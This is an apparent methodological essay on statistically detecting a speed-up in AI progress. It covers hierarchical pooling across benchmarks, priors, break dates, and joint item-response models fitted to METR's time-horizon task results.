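| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Inverse-gamma, both parameters 0.001 | 0.55 |

Analysts have used both inverse-gamma priors as neutral defaults, but here the two priors give growth ratios of 1.2 and 1.7 on the fourth benchmark.

Gelman recommends a flat prior on the spread itself when there are about five or more groups. With fewer, the flat prior leaves too much probability on very large spreads. With four groups, the posterior density falls only as the inverse cube of the spread. In the invented example, the posterior's 95th percentile is about 1.7, at which a typical benchmark would differ from the mean ratio by a factor of more than five. With one or two groups, the flat prior doesn't yield a valid posterior.

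For small numbers of groups, Gelman suggests the half-Cauchy, a bell-shaped curve restricted to positive values with a long, gently sloping tail. Its scale should be a little higher than any spread the analyst expects. With a scale of 0.5, the 95th percentile of the spread in the invented example drops to about 0.75.

Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue for this prior as a default. Simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) lend some support. In most settings, half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates of the spread than inverse-gamma priors, but wider intervals.

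Translating the scale into growth rates makes it easier to choose. With a common mean of about 0.6, a spread of 0.3 implies that progress slowed on about one benchmark in 50. A spread of 1 implies that it slowed on more than one in four, which would be surprising if better AI models cause most of the gains. A spread of 1 might still be defensible if developers train hard for a few kinds of task at the expense of the rest.

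### Merging the scores first

The ECI works in the opposite order, merging the benchmark results before the analyst looks for a single bend in the merged scores. This resembles complete pooling, because the index has only one slope to change. If growth doubled on three of four equally weighted benchmarks and stayed the same on the fourth, an average of the log ratios would show growth rising by a factor of about 1.7. The average would be the same if growth had risen by that factor on all four, so an analyst with only the average couldn't tell these cases apart.

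Merging benchmarks into an index first has a large advantage, though, because the index can link older tests to newer ones. Estimating a slope change from a single benchmark requires scores from both sides of the break, and few benchmarks last long enough to provide them.

In Ho and colleagues' data, 20 of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five AI models in common with METR's time-horizon data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 AI models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but has scores for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. The gaps are systematic because developers had stopped reporting the early tests by the time the later ones existed.

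Partial pooling will still estimate a slope change for a benchmark with no scores before the break, but that estimate comes from the other benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits a hierarchical model to nine agent benchmarks, warns that hierarchical priors can't supply evidence about disconnected parts of the data. A table of 30 partially pooled slope changes could therefore contain information about only five or six of them.

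### Is WeirdML noise or an exception?

WeirdML was the only one of Epoch AI's four metrics where a straight line predicted best. The comparison didn't include a standard error for WeirdML's slope change, so we have to guess it to judge whether that result is surprising.

Suppose the growth rate rose by a factor of about 2.5 on the benchmarks that sped up. This is in the middle of Epoch's range and corresponds to a log ratio of 0.9. Suppose also that the log ratios vary around that value with a spread of 0.3, and that WeirdML's estimated log ratio is exactly zero. The table compares two explanations for WeirdML's estimate. The first is that WeirdML sped up like the other benchmarks and its estimate is low by chance. The second, which has a prior probability of 30%, is that progress on WeirdML didn't speed up.

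| Standard error of WeirdML's log ratio | Bayes factor for no speed-up | Probability of no speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 22 | 91% |

With a standard error of 1, the straight line counts mostly as noise, but with a standard error of 0.25, the line is strong evidence that only some skills have sped up.

The true figure is probably nearer the middle. WeirdML has about a year of data from before reasoning models. If four records are spread evenly over a year and scatter by 1.5 points around a trend of 6 points a year, the slope has a standard error of 2 points a year, or a third of the slope. Doubling the scatter raises the standard error to two-thirds of the slope. On this rough basis, the Bayes factor is somewhere between 2 and 10, which is enough to take the exception seriously but not to establish it.

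Extending the series backwards would help most. When records arrive at a steady rate, the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the length of the series raised to the power 1.5, so doubling the early period to two years would cut the error by a factor of nearly three.

The table allows for two kinds of benchmark, whereas the standard hierarchical model assumes that slope changes follow a single normal distribution. Under that assumption, an outlier is usually due to chance, so the fit moves it towards the mean. If reasoning models helped with some skills and not others, this adjustment would be wrong because the mean would describe neither group. A mixture of two distributions, or a single distribution with heavier tails, moves outliers less.

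Partial pooling also assumes that the analyst has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect a larger change on one benchmark than on another. Statisticians call this exchangeability. It is doubtful for WeirdML, whose limits on attempts and tools are unlike the conditions of most recent training. The usual repair is to let the mean depend on a known feature of the benchmark:

$$d_b\sim N(\mu+\gamma x_b,\,\omega^2)$$

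where $x_b$ is 1 for benchmarks with that kind of restriction and 0 for the others. But with only WeirdML in the restricted group, the data can't separate the effect of the restriction, $\gamma$, from everything else that is peculiar to WeirdML. A second restricted benchmark that also showed no speed-up would be worth more than several extra unrestricted ones that did.

Epoch's four metrics overlap. The ECI includes WeirdML and FrontierMath, and FrontierMath is also part of the mathematics index, so pooling all four metrics would count some scores twice. A proper analysis would start from the individual benchmarks and leave the ECI out.

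### One break date or several

The slope changes so far have all assumed a known break date. If the date is uncertain, the analyst has to decide whether the benchmarks share it. With a shared date, the Bayes factors of the individual benchmarks multiply at each date before averaging. With separate dates, the averaging comes first:

$$B_{\text{shared}}=\sum_c \pi_c\prod_b B_{b,c},\qquad B_{\text{separate}}=\prod_b\sum_c \pi_c B_{b,c}$$

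Suppose there are ten possible dates, all equally likely, and each of four benchmarks gives a Bayes factor of 5 at one date and 0.8 at the rest. If all four favour the same date, the shared-date model gives a Bayes factor of 63 and the separate-date model gives 2.2. If each favours a different date, the shared-date model gives only 1.3, while the separate-date model still gives 2.2. None of the four benchmarks is convincing alone, so nearly all of the 63 comes from the dates matching.

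A new training method affects all of a model's benchmark scores from the day the model is released, which is a good reason to expect benchmarks to share a break date. Gains can still arrive at different times, because developers may apply a method to mathematics first and to long software tasks half a year later. Epoch's earlier break dates of April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for METR's time horizons could reflect such a delay, although the uncertainty in the dates is enough to explain the gap.

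A model between these two extremes can let each benchmark's changepoint date vary around a common date by, say, three months. This applies partial pooling to dates instead of slopes, and it needs a separate prior on the spread of the dates.

### Floors, ceilings and tests chosen for difficulty

Benchmarks can also bend for reasons unrelated to AI progress. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone earns 25%. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect AI model scores about 95%. For WeirdML, Epoch AI rescales each raw score $p$ using the guessing rate $g$ and the highest achievable score $m$:

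$$p'=\max\left(0,\;\frac{p-g}{m-g}\right)$$

Rescaling matters most near the guessing floor and the ceiling. On the multiple-choice test above, a rise from 30% to 40% adds 1.27 to the log odds after rescaling but only 0.44 before it. A rise from 80% to 93% adds 2.23 after rescaling and 1.20 before. An analyst who ignores the guessing floor understates early progress and can find a speed-up that never happened. Ignoring the ceiling understates late progress and can make a real speed-up look like a slowdown.

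The ceiling on a benchmark's scores is hard to know before AI models reach it. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores on five benchmarks. The curves for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, levelled off at 94% and 92%. For HumanEval, a coding test, the estimated ceiling was 104%, which is impossible. For two mathematics tests, a straight line fitted best.

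People build new benchmarks from tasks that current AI models fail, so scores start near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because almost all the results so far lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve. If so, until more results arrive, the method will also overestimate the capability of any AI model that does well on such a benchmark.

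Selection also changes the meaning of the common mean $\mu$. Partial pooling treats the benchmarks as draws from a larger population, which consists of tests that people wanted to build and expected AI models to improve on. A high $\mu$ is evidence that growth will be fast on the next benchmark of that kind, but much weaker evidence about skills that nobody has tried to measure.

New versions of a test can also create bends. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares METR's old and new time horizons for seven AI models that had both. On a log scale, horizons rose 1.21 times as fast in the new version as in the old one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A series that switched versions at the suspected break, with no adjustment, would show a log slope ratio of 0.19 even if progress had been steady. That is about two-thirds of the 0.3 spread in the invented example.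 Costa estimates that detecting a 10% mismatch would take about 31 AI models scored on both versions.

### The same AI models take every test

The standard errors in the invented example assume that each benchmark's errors are independent. In practice, the benchmarks mostly test the same AI models. If a developer happens to release an unusually strong AI model just after the break, the slope rises on every benchmark at once. If $n$ estimates have equally large errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, their average is only as precise as that of

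$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. Four series with a correlation of 0.5 carry the information of 1.6. Adding more benchmarks soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 in this case. Testing the same AI models on a hundred more benchmarks wouldn't provide as much evidence about the average speed-up as three independent series.

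With that correlation, the standard error of the common mean under complete pooling in the invented example rises from 0.18 to 0.27. Multiplying the four Bayes factors, as in the calculation for a shared date, would also overstate the evidence because it ignores the correlation.

Comparisons between benchmarks become more precise, however, because shared errors cancel. The first and fourth invented benchmarks differ by 0.9, which is 1.5 standard errors from zero if the errors are independent (standard error 0.58) and 2.1 if their correlation is 0.5 (standard error 0.44). Correlated errors therefore strengthen the evidence that the fourth benchmark is different, even though they weaken the evidence for a general speed-up. An analyst who ignores the correlation will tend to underestimate the spread between benchmarks and pool too much.

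The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. The relevant figure is the correlation that remains between benchmark scores after removing each benchmark's trend. Published correlations are higher, but they include the trend. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average of 0.79 between pairs of twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard, and much of that arises because newer AI models are better at everything.

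Results can also share a source. Costa collected 71 quantitative results on frontier AI progress, and 52 of them came from METR. A similar formula for effective numbers gives the equivalent of 1.85 equally represented sources. The sample shows how easily dozens of data points can depend on one set of tasks and one way of scoring them, though it isn't a census.

### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis suggests that the 2024 speed-up in the ECI and METR's time horizons may be a shared artefact, because both scales may have changed around the time reasoning models appeared.

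For the ECI, he points to the many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. By his calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate AI models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The new benchmarks also cover the skills that reasoning models are best at, so adding them biases the index towards those models.

METR's task set also combines different collections. The shortest tasks come from a collection of simple software actions, and most of the longer ones come from a collection of complete software tasks. A long task requires many correct steps in a row, so a small gain in reliability per step produces a large gain in the success rate. The trend in METR's scores steepens at about the point where AI models could already complete the short tasks and were beginning to make progress on the long ones. WeirdML is a single benchmark that separates models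 less sharply, and its trend shows no bend, as Lewis would predict.

One reply is that the ECI already accounts for sharper benchmarks by giving each its own slope $\alpha_b$, so a sharper test should produce larger gaps in percentage scores but not in capability. Lewis accepts the mathematics but notes that it works only if all benchmarks follow the same S-curve apart from shifting and stretching, and he doubts that they do.

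A fixed set of tests gives better evidence because new benchmarks can't skew the result. Krakauer combined the scores of 19 AI models on the same five benchmarks and rescaled the result from 0 for the weakest model to 100 for the strongest. GPT-4 scored 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100. These scores imply growth of about 24 points a year up to May 2024 and 42 points a year over the following four months. Krakauer also describes growth as accelerating around mid-2024.

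This removes the effect of adding new tests but doesn't answer the rest of the objection. The five tests include difficult mathematics and science questions, and the frontier could have moved from the easier tests to the harder ones in 2024, just as it did within METR's tasks. The combined score is also a weighted sum of percentages, so its spacing is no more natural than the ECI's. The faster rate depends on two AI models released four months apart. DeepSeek R1, released the following January, scored 100 as well, probably because the tests left little room for higher scores.

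Estimating slope changes within individual benchmarks would test the objection more directly. If growth sped up on benchmarks with fixed questions, including the easier ones, new or sharper tests can't be the whole explanation. If it sped up only on benchmarks that separate AI models sharply, that would support Lewis. In the hierarchical model, the feature $x_b$ would be how sharply a benchmark separates models, and a $\gamma$ well above zero would support him. This test requires enough long-lived benchmarks that separate models sharply and enough that don't.

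Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to count the ECI and METR's horizons as somewhat more than one piece of evidence but well under two. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, together they would provide as much information as 1.3 independent series.

### Does one ability explain the scores?

The case for complete pooling would be stronger if AI models differed along a single dimension. Recent studies mostly find one dominant dimension and some structure that it doesn't explain.

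Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain the correlations between tests. The data were the 96 AI model configurations on the leaderboard that had scores on all twelve benchmarks as of July 2026. The standard rule for choosing the number of abilities gave only one. In a version with three, the first explained 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. This fell to 59.6% after Zhu removed the trend with release date, but the interval for the drop includes zero.

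Yet several abilities predicted scores better than one. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks of paid professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variance, and three abilities explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees.

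The number of abilities found also depends on the method. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham that found two main components in nearly the same data as theirs. One is general capability, and the other is a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is typical of Claude models. Zhu cites another study that found eight factors in the scores of 60 AI models.

Krakauer reports that the dominant dimension has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among AI models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer acknowledges that the later group's four AI models are too few to confirm a second dimension. Several of them also scored near the maximum on the easier tests, which by itself weakens correlations.

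None of this shows whether *growth* changed equally on all benchmarks. Suppose one benchmark improves steadily for two years while growth on another doubles halfway through. Without noise, their scores still have a correlation of 0.99, so a factor analysis would find a single ability even though only one growth rate changed. One dimension can therefore be enough to rank AI models and still hide the differences that matter for judging whether progress accelerated.

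### What has been published

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, introduced *HiBayES*, a general framework for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results with a nested structure, such as repeated attempts at tasks within a benchmark. It aims to estimate capabilities, with realistic estimates of uncertainty, when testing is expensive. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that ignoring this structure can produce spurious differences between AI models. It adds that hierarchical methods "remain largely absent from AI evaluation practice".

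*Agent Evaluation Reliability* is closer to this problem because it pools across benchmarks. It separates the part of an AI model's performance that should carry over to new benchmarks from the part specific to one benchmark. Adding tasks to each benchmark reduces one source of error, but only adding benchmarks reduces the uncertainty from differences between them. The same is true of slope changes. Adding a thousand questions to WeirdML would make the estimate of its own slope change more precise, but would reveal little about how much slope changes vary between benchmarks.

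*AI Cartography* (2026) pools slopes as well as levels, but its slopes describe how scores rise with model size, not with time. It compares the average slope with the variation around it by dividing the squared average by the variance. The same ratio for slope changes, $\mu^2/\omega^2$, would be a useful summary of how general a speed-up is. In the invented example, the ratio is 4.5 when the spread is 0.3 and 0.35 when the spread is 1.

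None of these works pools changes in growth over time, and no other published analysis appears to do so. It is therefore unknown how much these changes vary between AI benchmarks, and any partially pooled estimate of the 2024 speed-up would have to start from an assumed spread.

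## Fitting task results and the trend in one statistical model

Besides pooling evidence from other benchmarks, an analyst can use the individual task results that the scores summarize. METR's current set has 228 tasks, and each AI model usually attempts each one eight times, so a single time horizon summarizes well over a thousand passes and failures.

Most published trends come from a two-stage analysis. METR, for example, first fits a success curve to each AI model's results separately to estimate that model's time horizon. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons against release date. METR resamples its data to put error bars on the result, but it fits the line as if every horizon were exact and equally reliable.

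### What the two-stage analysis misses

Errors that differ from one AI model to the next do limited harm, because they appear as scatter around the line and widen its error bars. But fitting the line this way gives imprecise scores too much weight. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from under two hours to over twenty, implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, compared with about 0.5 for the factor-of-two errors typical of earlier AI models. If AI models also vary around the trend by half a doubling, Claude Opus 4.5 should have about half the weight of an earlier one.

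Shared errors are more dangerous because all the AI models attempt the same tasks, so a misjudged task length shifts several horizons together. In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times, and that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

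Suppose the horizon had been doubling twice a year and went from one hour to four in the latest year, but METR's researchers had overestimated the length of the long tasks by 50%. The measured horizon would go from one hour to six, which is 2.6 doublings instead of 2, so the growth rate would appear to have risen by 29%. The error would not show up in the scatter around the trend line, because the recent AI models would all shift together.

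### The joint alternative, layer by layer

A joint statistical model connects the task results to the trend through four layers and estimates them all at once.

**Task outcomes.** The probability that AI model $j$ solves task $i$ depends on the gap between its ability $\theta_j$ and the task's difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j-b_i)\big)$$

The discrimination $a_i$ describes how sharply task $i$ separates strong AI models from weak ones. This is an item response model, a type of model psychologists developed for exams. It has the same form as the equation behind the ECI, with a single task in place of a whole benchmark.

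**Task difficulty.** Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time $\ell_i$, but tasks of the same length can differ:

$$b_i=k_0+k\ln \ell_i+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau_b^2)$$

**AI model ability.** Each ability equals the trend's value on the release date $x_j$, plus whatever makes that AI model better or worse than others of its time:

$$\theta_j=f(x_j)+v_j,\qquad v_j\sim N(0,\tau_\theta^2)$$

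**The trend.** The function $f$ can be any of the shapes fitted to the ECI, such as a bend or a straight line, $f(x)=g_0+gx$.

The time horizon is the task length whose average difficulty equals the AI model's ability, so $\ln h_j=(\theta_j-k_0)/k$. If ability rises linearly by $g$ per year, the horizon doubles every $k\ln 2/g$ years.

The posterior covers the difficulties, abilities and trend together, so the uncertainty in the trend includes the uncertainty in the difficulties and abilities. For example, the results may leave it unclear whether the four-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI models. In that case, some draws from the posterior will have lower difficulties for those tasks and lower abilities for all the recent AI models, while other draws won't.

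The fit also pulls each ability estimate part of the way towards the trend, which is called partial pooling. If the task results determine an ability to within 0.4 doublings, and AI models vary around the trend by 0.5 doublings, the estimate moves 39% of the way to the trend line. The fitted abilities therefore lie closer to the assumed shape than estimates from the task results alone. An analyst who fits a straight line and then looks for a bend in the fitted abilities will tend to underestimate the bend.

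### Moss's reanalysis of METR's data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a joint statistical model like this one to METR's newer task results, which covered models up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Tasks of equal length varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

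With a straight trend, the estimated doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1 months, or 2.4 to 3.2 doublings a year). METR's two-stage analysis gave almost the same figure, 131 days, for AI models released since 2023. Moss agrees that METR's approach "gets the main story right".

He also tried a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve, which levels off. The four shapes fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table shows when the 50% time horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work under each shape. Moss takes the 125-year figure from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

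| Trend | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either task length. The dates from the other three curves differ by up to 10 months for the shorter length and 31 months for the longer one. Weighting the straight line at 80% and the quadratic at 20% gives a mean date of January 2032 for the 125-year horizon, and reversing the weights gives June 2030. That difference comes almost entirely from the prior, because the task results barely favour one shape over another.

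Moss also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at some future date. The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior, so a forecaster who entered an expected date of 2030 or 2040 would get roughly the same date back. Reporting such a posterior as a finding from METR's data would be misleading, however many task results went into the fit.

Moss's two main caveats are that he treated the human completion times as known, which makes his intervals too narrow, and that he did no prior sensitivity analysis. AI coding tools chose the priors, which he thought looked reasonable. He didn't expect them to matter much with so much data. That is plausible for the abilities, each estimated from hundreds of task results, but less so for the trend, which is fitted to only one ability per AI model. Adding tasks makes the ability estimates more precise but doesn't add any new release dates.

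### The replies from METR

In a reply to Moss, Kwa pointed out that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly steepening power law would fit the full period best. Moss then refitted his four trend shapes with the older results included, and they again scored about equally. But the early AI models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss didn't fit a trend with a kink because each run took so long.

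Much of the exchange was about horizons at 80% success. Suppose that half the tasks of a given length have odds of success 20 times better than typical, and half have odds 20 times worse. If the typical odds are 4 to 1, a typical task has an 80% chance of success, but the two groups have chances of 99% and 17%, so a randomly chosen task of that length has only a 58% chance. If the typical odds are 1 to 1, the two groups' chances average 50%, so both definitions give 50%.

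Moss argued that METR's published 80% horizons describe the typical task and are roughly ten times too long for a randomly chosen one. Kwa replied that METR's success curve averages over all tasks of each length, so it is closer to the definition based on a randomly chosen task. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR's approach described typical tasks, but still doubted that it matched the random-task definition.

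Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian version. His 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were far below METR's. Barry suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times were only estimates. In Moss's fit, errors in those estimates count as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the horizon for a random task. Barry recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times.

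The dispute matters little for acceleration, because in Moss's calculations switching definitions delays the forecast dates by 10 to 20 months but leaves the growth rate unchanged.

### Leave-one-out scores

Moss compared his four shapes by how well they predict data they haven't seen. For each result $y_i$, the analyst finds the probability that the statistical model gives it after fitting all the other results $y_{-i}$, then adds up the logarithms:

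$$\text{elpd}_{\text{loo}}=\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid y_{-i})$$

Refitting a large statistical model thousands of times would take too long, so *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) uses an approximation that reweights the draws from a single fit.

Moss's best and worst shapes differed by about 6 points in total log score, a factor of about 400 ($e^6$), but that gap is close to its standard error. With 3,000 results and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the per-result difference between two shapes, the standard error is 5.5 points.

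The usual procedure of leaving out one task result at a time is also a weak test of the trend, because an AI model's other results already determine its ability fairly well, whatever the trend's shape. If two trends differ by 0.2 doublings on the model's release date, then with the 39% pooling from the earlier example, the estimated ability differs by only 0.08 doublings, and the predicted success rate on a borderline task by about one percentage point. Two trend shapes can therefore get nearly equal scores even if one describes progress better.

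Leaving out every result for one AI model is a harder test, because the prediction then has to come from the trend. Leaving out all later AI models, as Epoch AI did with its expanding window, is harder still and closer to real forecasting.

The choice of what to leave out also matters for the task layers. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of the sets of attempts by one AI model on one task were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. If one attempt out of eight is left out, the other seven therefore give much information about its result. For a similar reason, METR leaves out whole families of related tasks when it tests its success curves.

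### Why a 64% stacking weight is not a 64% probability

Tomas Korenblit added the bend that Moss had left out, in an informal comment under a copy of Moss's post. His model allows for errors in the human times, and its leave-one-out score depended heavily on the distribution chosen for those errors. A heavy-tailed Student-t distribution scored −1,097.5, compared with −1,164.9 for a log-normal and −1,219.3 for a Weibull, where higher is better.

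The result for the trend was less clear. The model with a bend in early 2024 got only 64% of the stacking weight, and he said a straight line fitted almost equally well. He published his code, but the comment includes no interval for the break date and no test of other priors on the bend.

Stacking combines the predictions of several statistical models. It chooses weights $w_k$, which are non-negative and add up to 1, to maximize the leave-one-out score of the mixture:

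$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i})$$

*Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yoo, 2018) describes the aim of stacking as a mixture as close as possible to the process that generated the data. A statistical model's posterior probability is instead proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, as in the calculations for the October 2025 bend.

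An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a model with a bend and a straight-line model have no parameters left to estimate. On 66 of 125 results, the bend model gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.6 and the straight-line model gives it 0.4. On the other 59, the probabilities are reversed.

| Results | Bend predicts better on | Stacking weight of the bend | Bayes factor for the bend |
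|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 66 | 64% | 17 |
| 250 | 132 | 64% | 292 |

At even prior odds, the bend has a probability of 94% on the smaller data set. Doubling the data in the same proportions raises that above 99%, but the stacking weight stays at 64% because the best mixture hasn't changed. Small changes in the data can also shift the weight a lot when two statistical models predict about equally well. If five of the 125 results had favoured the line instead, the bend's weight would have been 44%.

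Korenblit's 64% could accompany a Bayes factor well above or well below 1, so the example doesn't imply that there is strong evidence for a bend. A Bayes factor falls as the prior on the size of the bend gets wider, while a leave-one-out score barely changes, because the remaining data already constrain the slope change. A model with an unreasonably wide prior on the bend could therefore keep its stacking weight and still have a low posterior probability.

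Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for prediction because averaging by posterior probability can fail when none of the candidate models is true. This applies to AI progress because nobody thinks the trend is exactly two straight lines. Stacking is a sensible way to combine Korenblit's forecasts, but it doesn't estimate the probability that the trend bends.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

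Moss assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person takes. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing the line with a flexible curve, shared by all the AI models, that can flatten or steepen but never fall. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to linear elsewhere. An AI model that can do the 2-minute tasks is therefore close to doing the 30-minute ones.

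They checked the new curves by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Both versions of their method were more accurate than METR's shared-slope curve on all 12 measures, though most comparisons for individual AI models were too noisy to be conclusive. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era.

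Earlier work seems to point the other way. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted an item response model to several benchmarks and found that difficulty on METR's tasks was roughly linear in the logarithm of human time, with an $R^2$ of 0.81. But a high $R^2$ over such a wide range can't rule out a flat stretch. Suppose tasks are spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, and difficulty rises exactly linearly with log human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. A straight line would still have an $R^2$ of 0.96.

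### How a distorted scale creates or hides a bend

Steady progress looks uneven when difficulty barely rises over a range of human time. In the next table, ability grows by two units a year. Each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty rises by only half a unit in total.

| Year | Ability | Time horizon | Doublings in the past half-year |
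|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 minutes | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 42 minutes | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 85 minutes | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 170 minutes | 1.0 |

Although growth in ability never sped up, an analyst looking at the horizons after one year would see a dramatic acceleration. A year later, the same series would look like a jump with the same growth rate before and after it.

The distortion can also hide a real acceleration in ability. If ability took two years to cross the flat stretch, at a quarter of a unit a year, the horizon would grow by about two doublings a year. If ability then sped up eightfold beyond it, to two units a year, the horizon would still grow by two doublings a year, and its trend would stay straight.

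GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so the frontier was crossing the flat stretch around the time of the suspected bend in 2024. However, the flat stretch probably didn't create the bend in METR's published series. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, matched METR's log horizons almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, and visibly better than their corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line conversion from time to difficulty largely leaves out the flat stretch, so its chart in effect shows ability, labelled in units of human time.

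Lewis objects that METR's longer tasks separate AI models more sharply, which would distort the ability scale. Nguyen and Fithian's model gives every task the same discrimination, so its ability estimates could still have this distortion. Testing Lewis's argument requires estimating a separate discrimination for each task or group of tasks.

They also use release dates only for plotting, and say they don't challenge the exponential growth. Their work improves the lower layers of a joint statistical model but doesn't include the trend. Someone would have to fit a trend to the corrected horizons to find out whether they bend at a different date or by a different amount.

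### METR's own tests of its assumptions

Barry's March 2026 note for METR examined how much the horizons depend on the choice of success curve. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, and METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end.

When each AI model's curve has its own slope, better results on short tasks can lower the model's estimated horizon. Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now be steeper. Across a range of reasonable curves, its horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. Giving all AI models the same slope produced the best predictions on left-out task families, which suggests that estimating a separate slope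 for each one adds more noise than information.

Small groups of tasks can affect a horizon estimate as much as the curve does. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspected that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

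He was least certain about errors in the human times. He found that 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, for the same reason that record ECI scores tend to be too high. This inflates the horizons of the strongest AI models.

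To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. According to METR, the adjusted horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, depending on the curve. Horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. However, the uncertainty is large enough that Barry couldn't rule out either no reduction or a 60% reduction.

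Lowering 12 hours to that range removes 0.6 to 0.8 doublings from the end of the series. Over the two years from the first AI model to the last, this reduces the growth rate by only 0.3 to 0.4 doublings a year, from about four. Over the last half-year alone, it reduces the rate by 1.2 to 1.6 doublings a year. Errors in human times therefore weaken claims of a very recent acceleration far more than claims about 2024.

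Most of the alternatives Barry tried gave results within METR's wide confidence intervals. He considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. He also lists reasonable changes he had not yet included: a separate discrimination for each task, difficulty that can differ from human time, and a fully Bayesian fit. A model that combined these changes with uncertain human times, Nguyen and Fithian's curve, and a bend in the trend would give the probability of a bend directly from METR's task results. It would still need a prior on the bend's date and size, and that prior would affect the result because the trend would rest on about 26 AI models.
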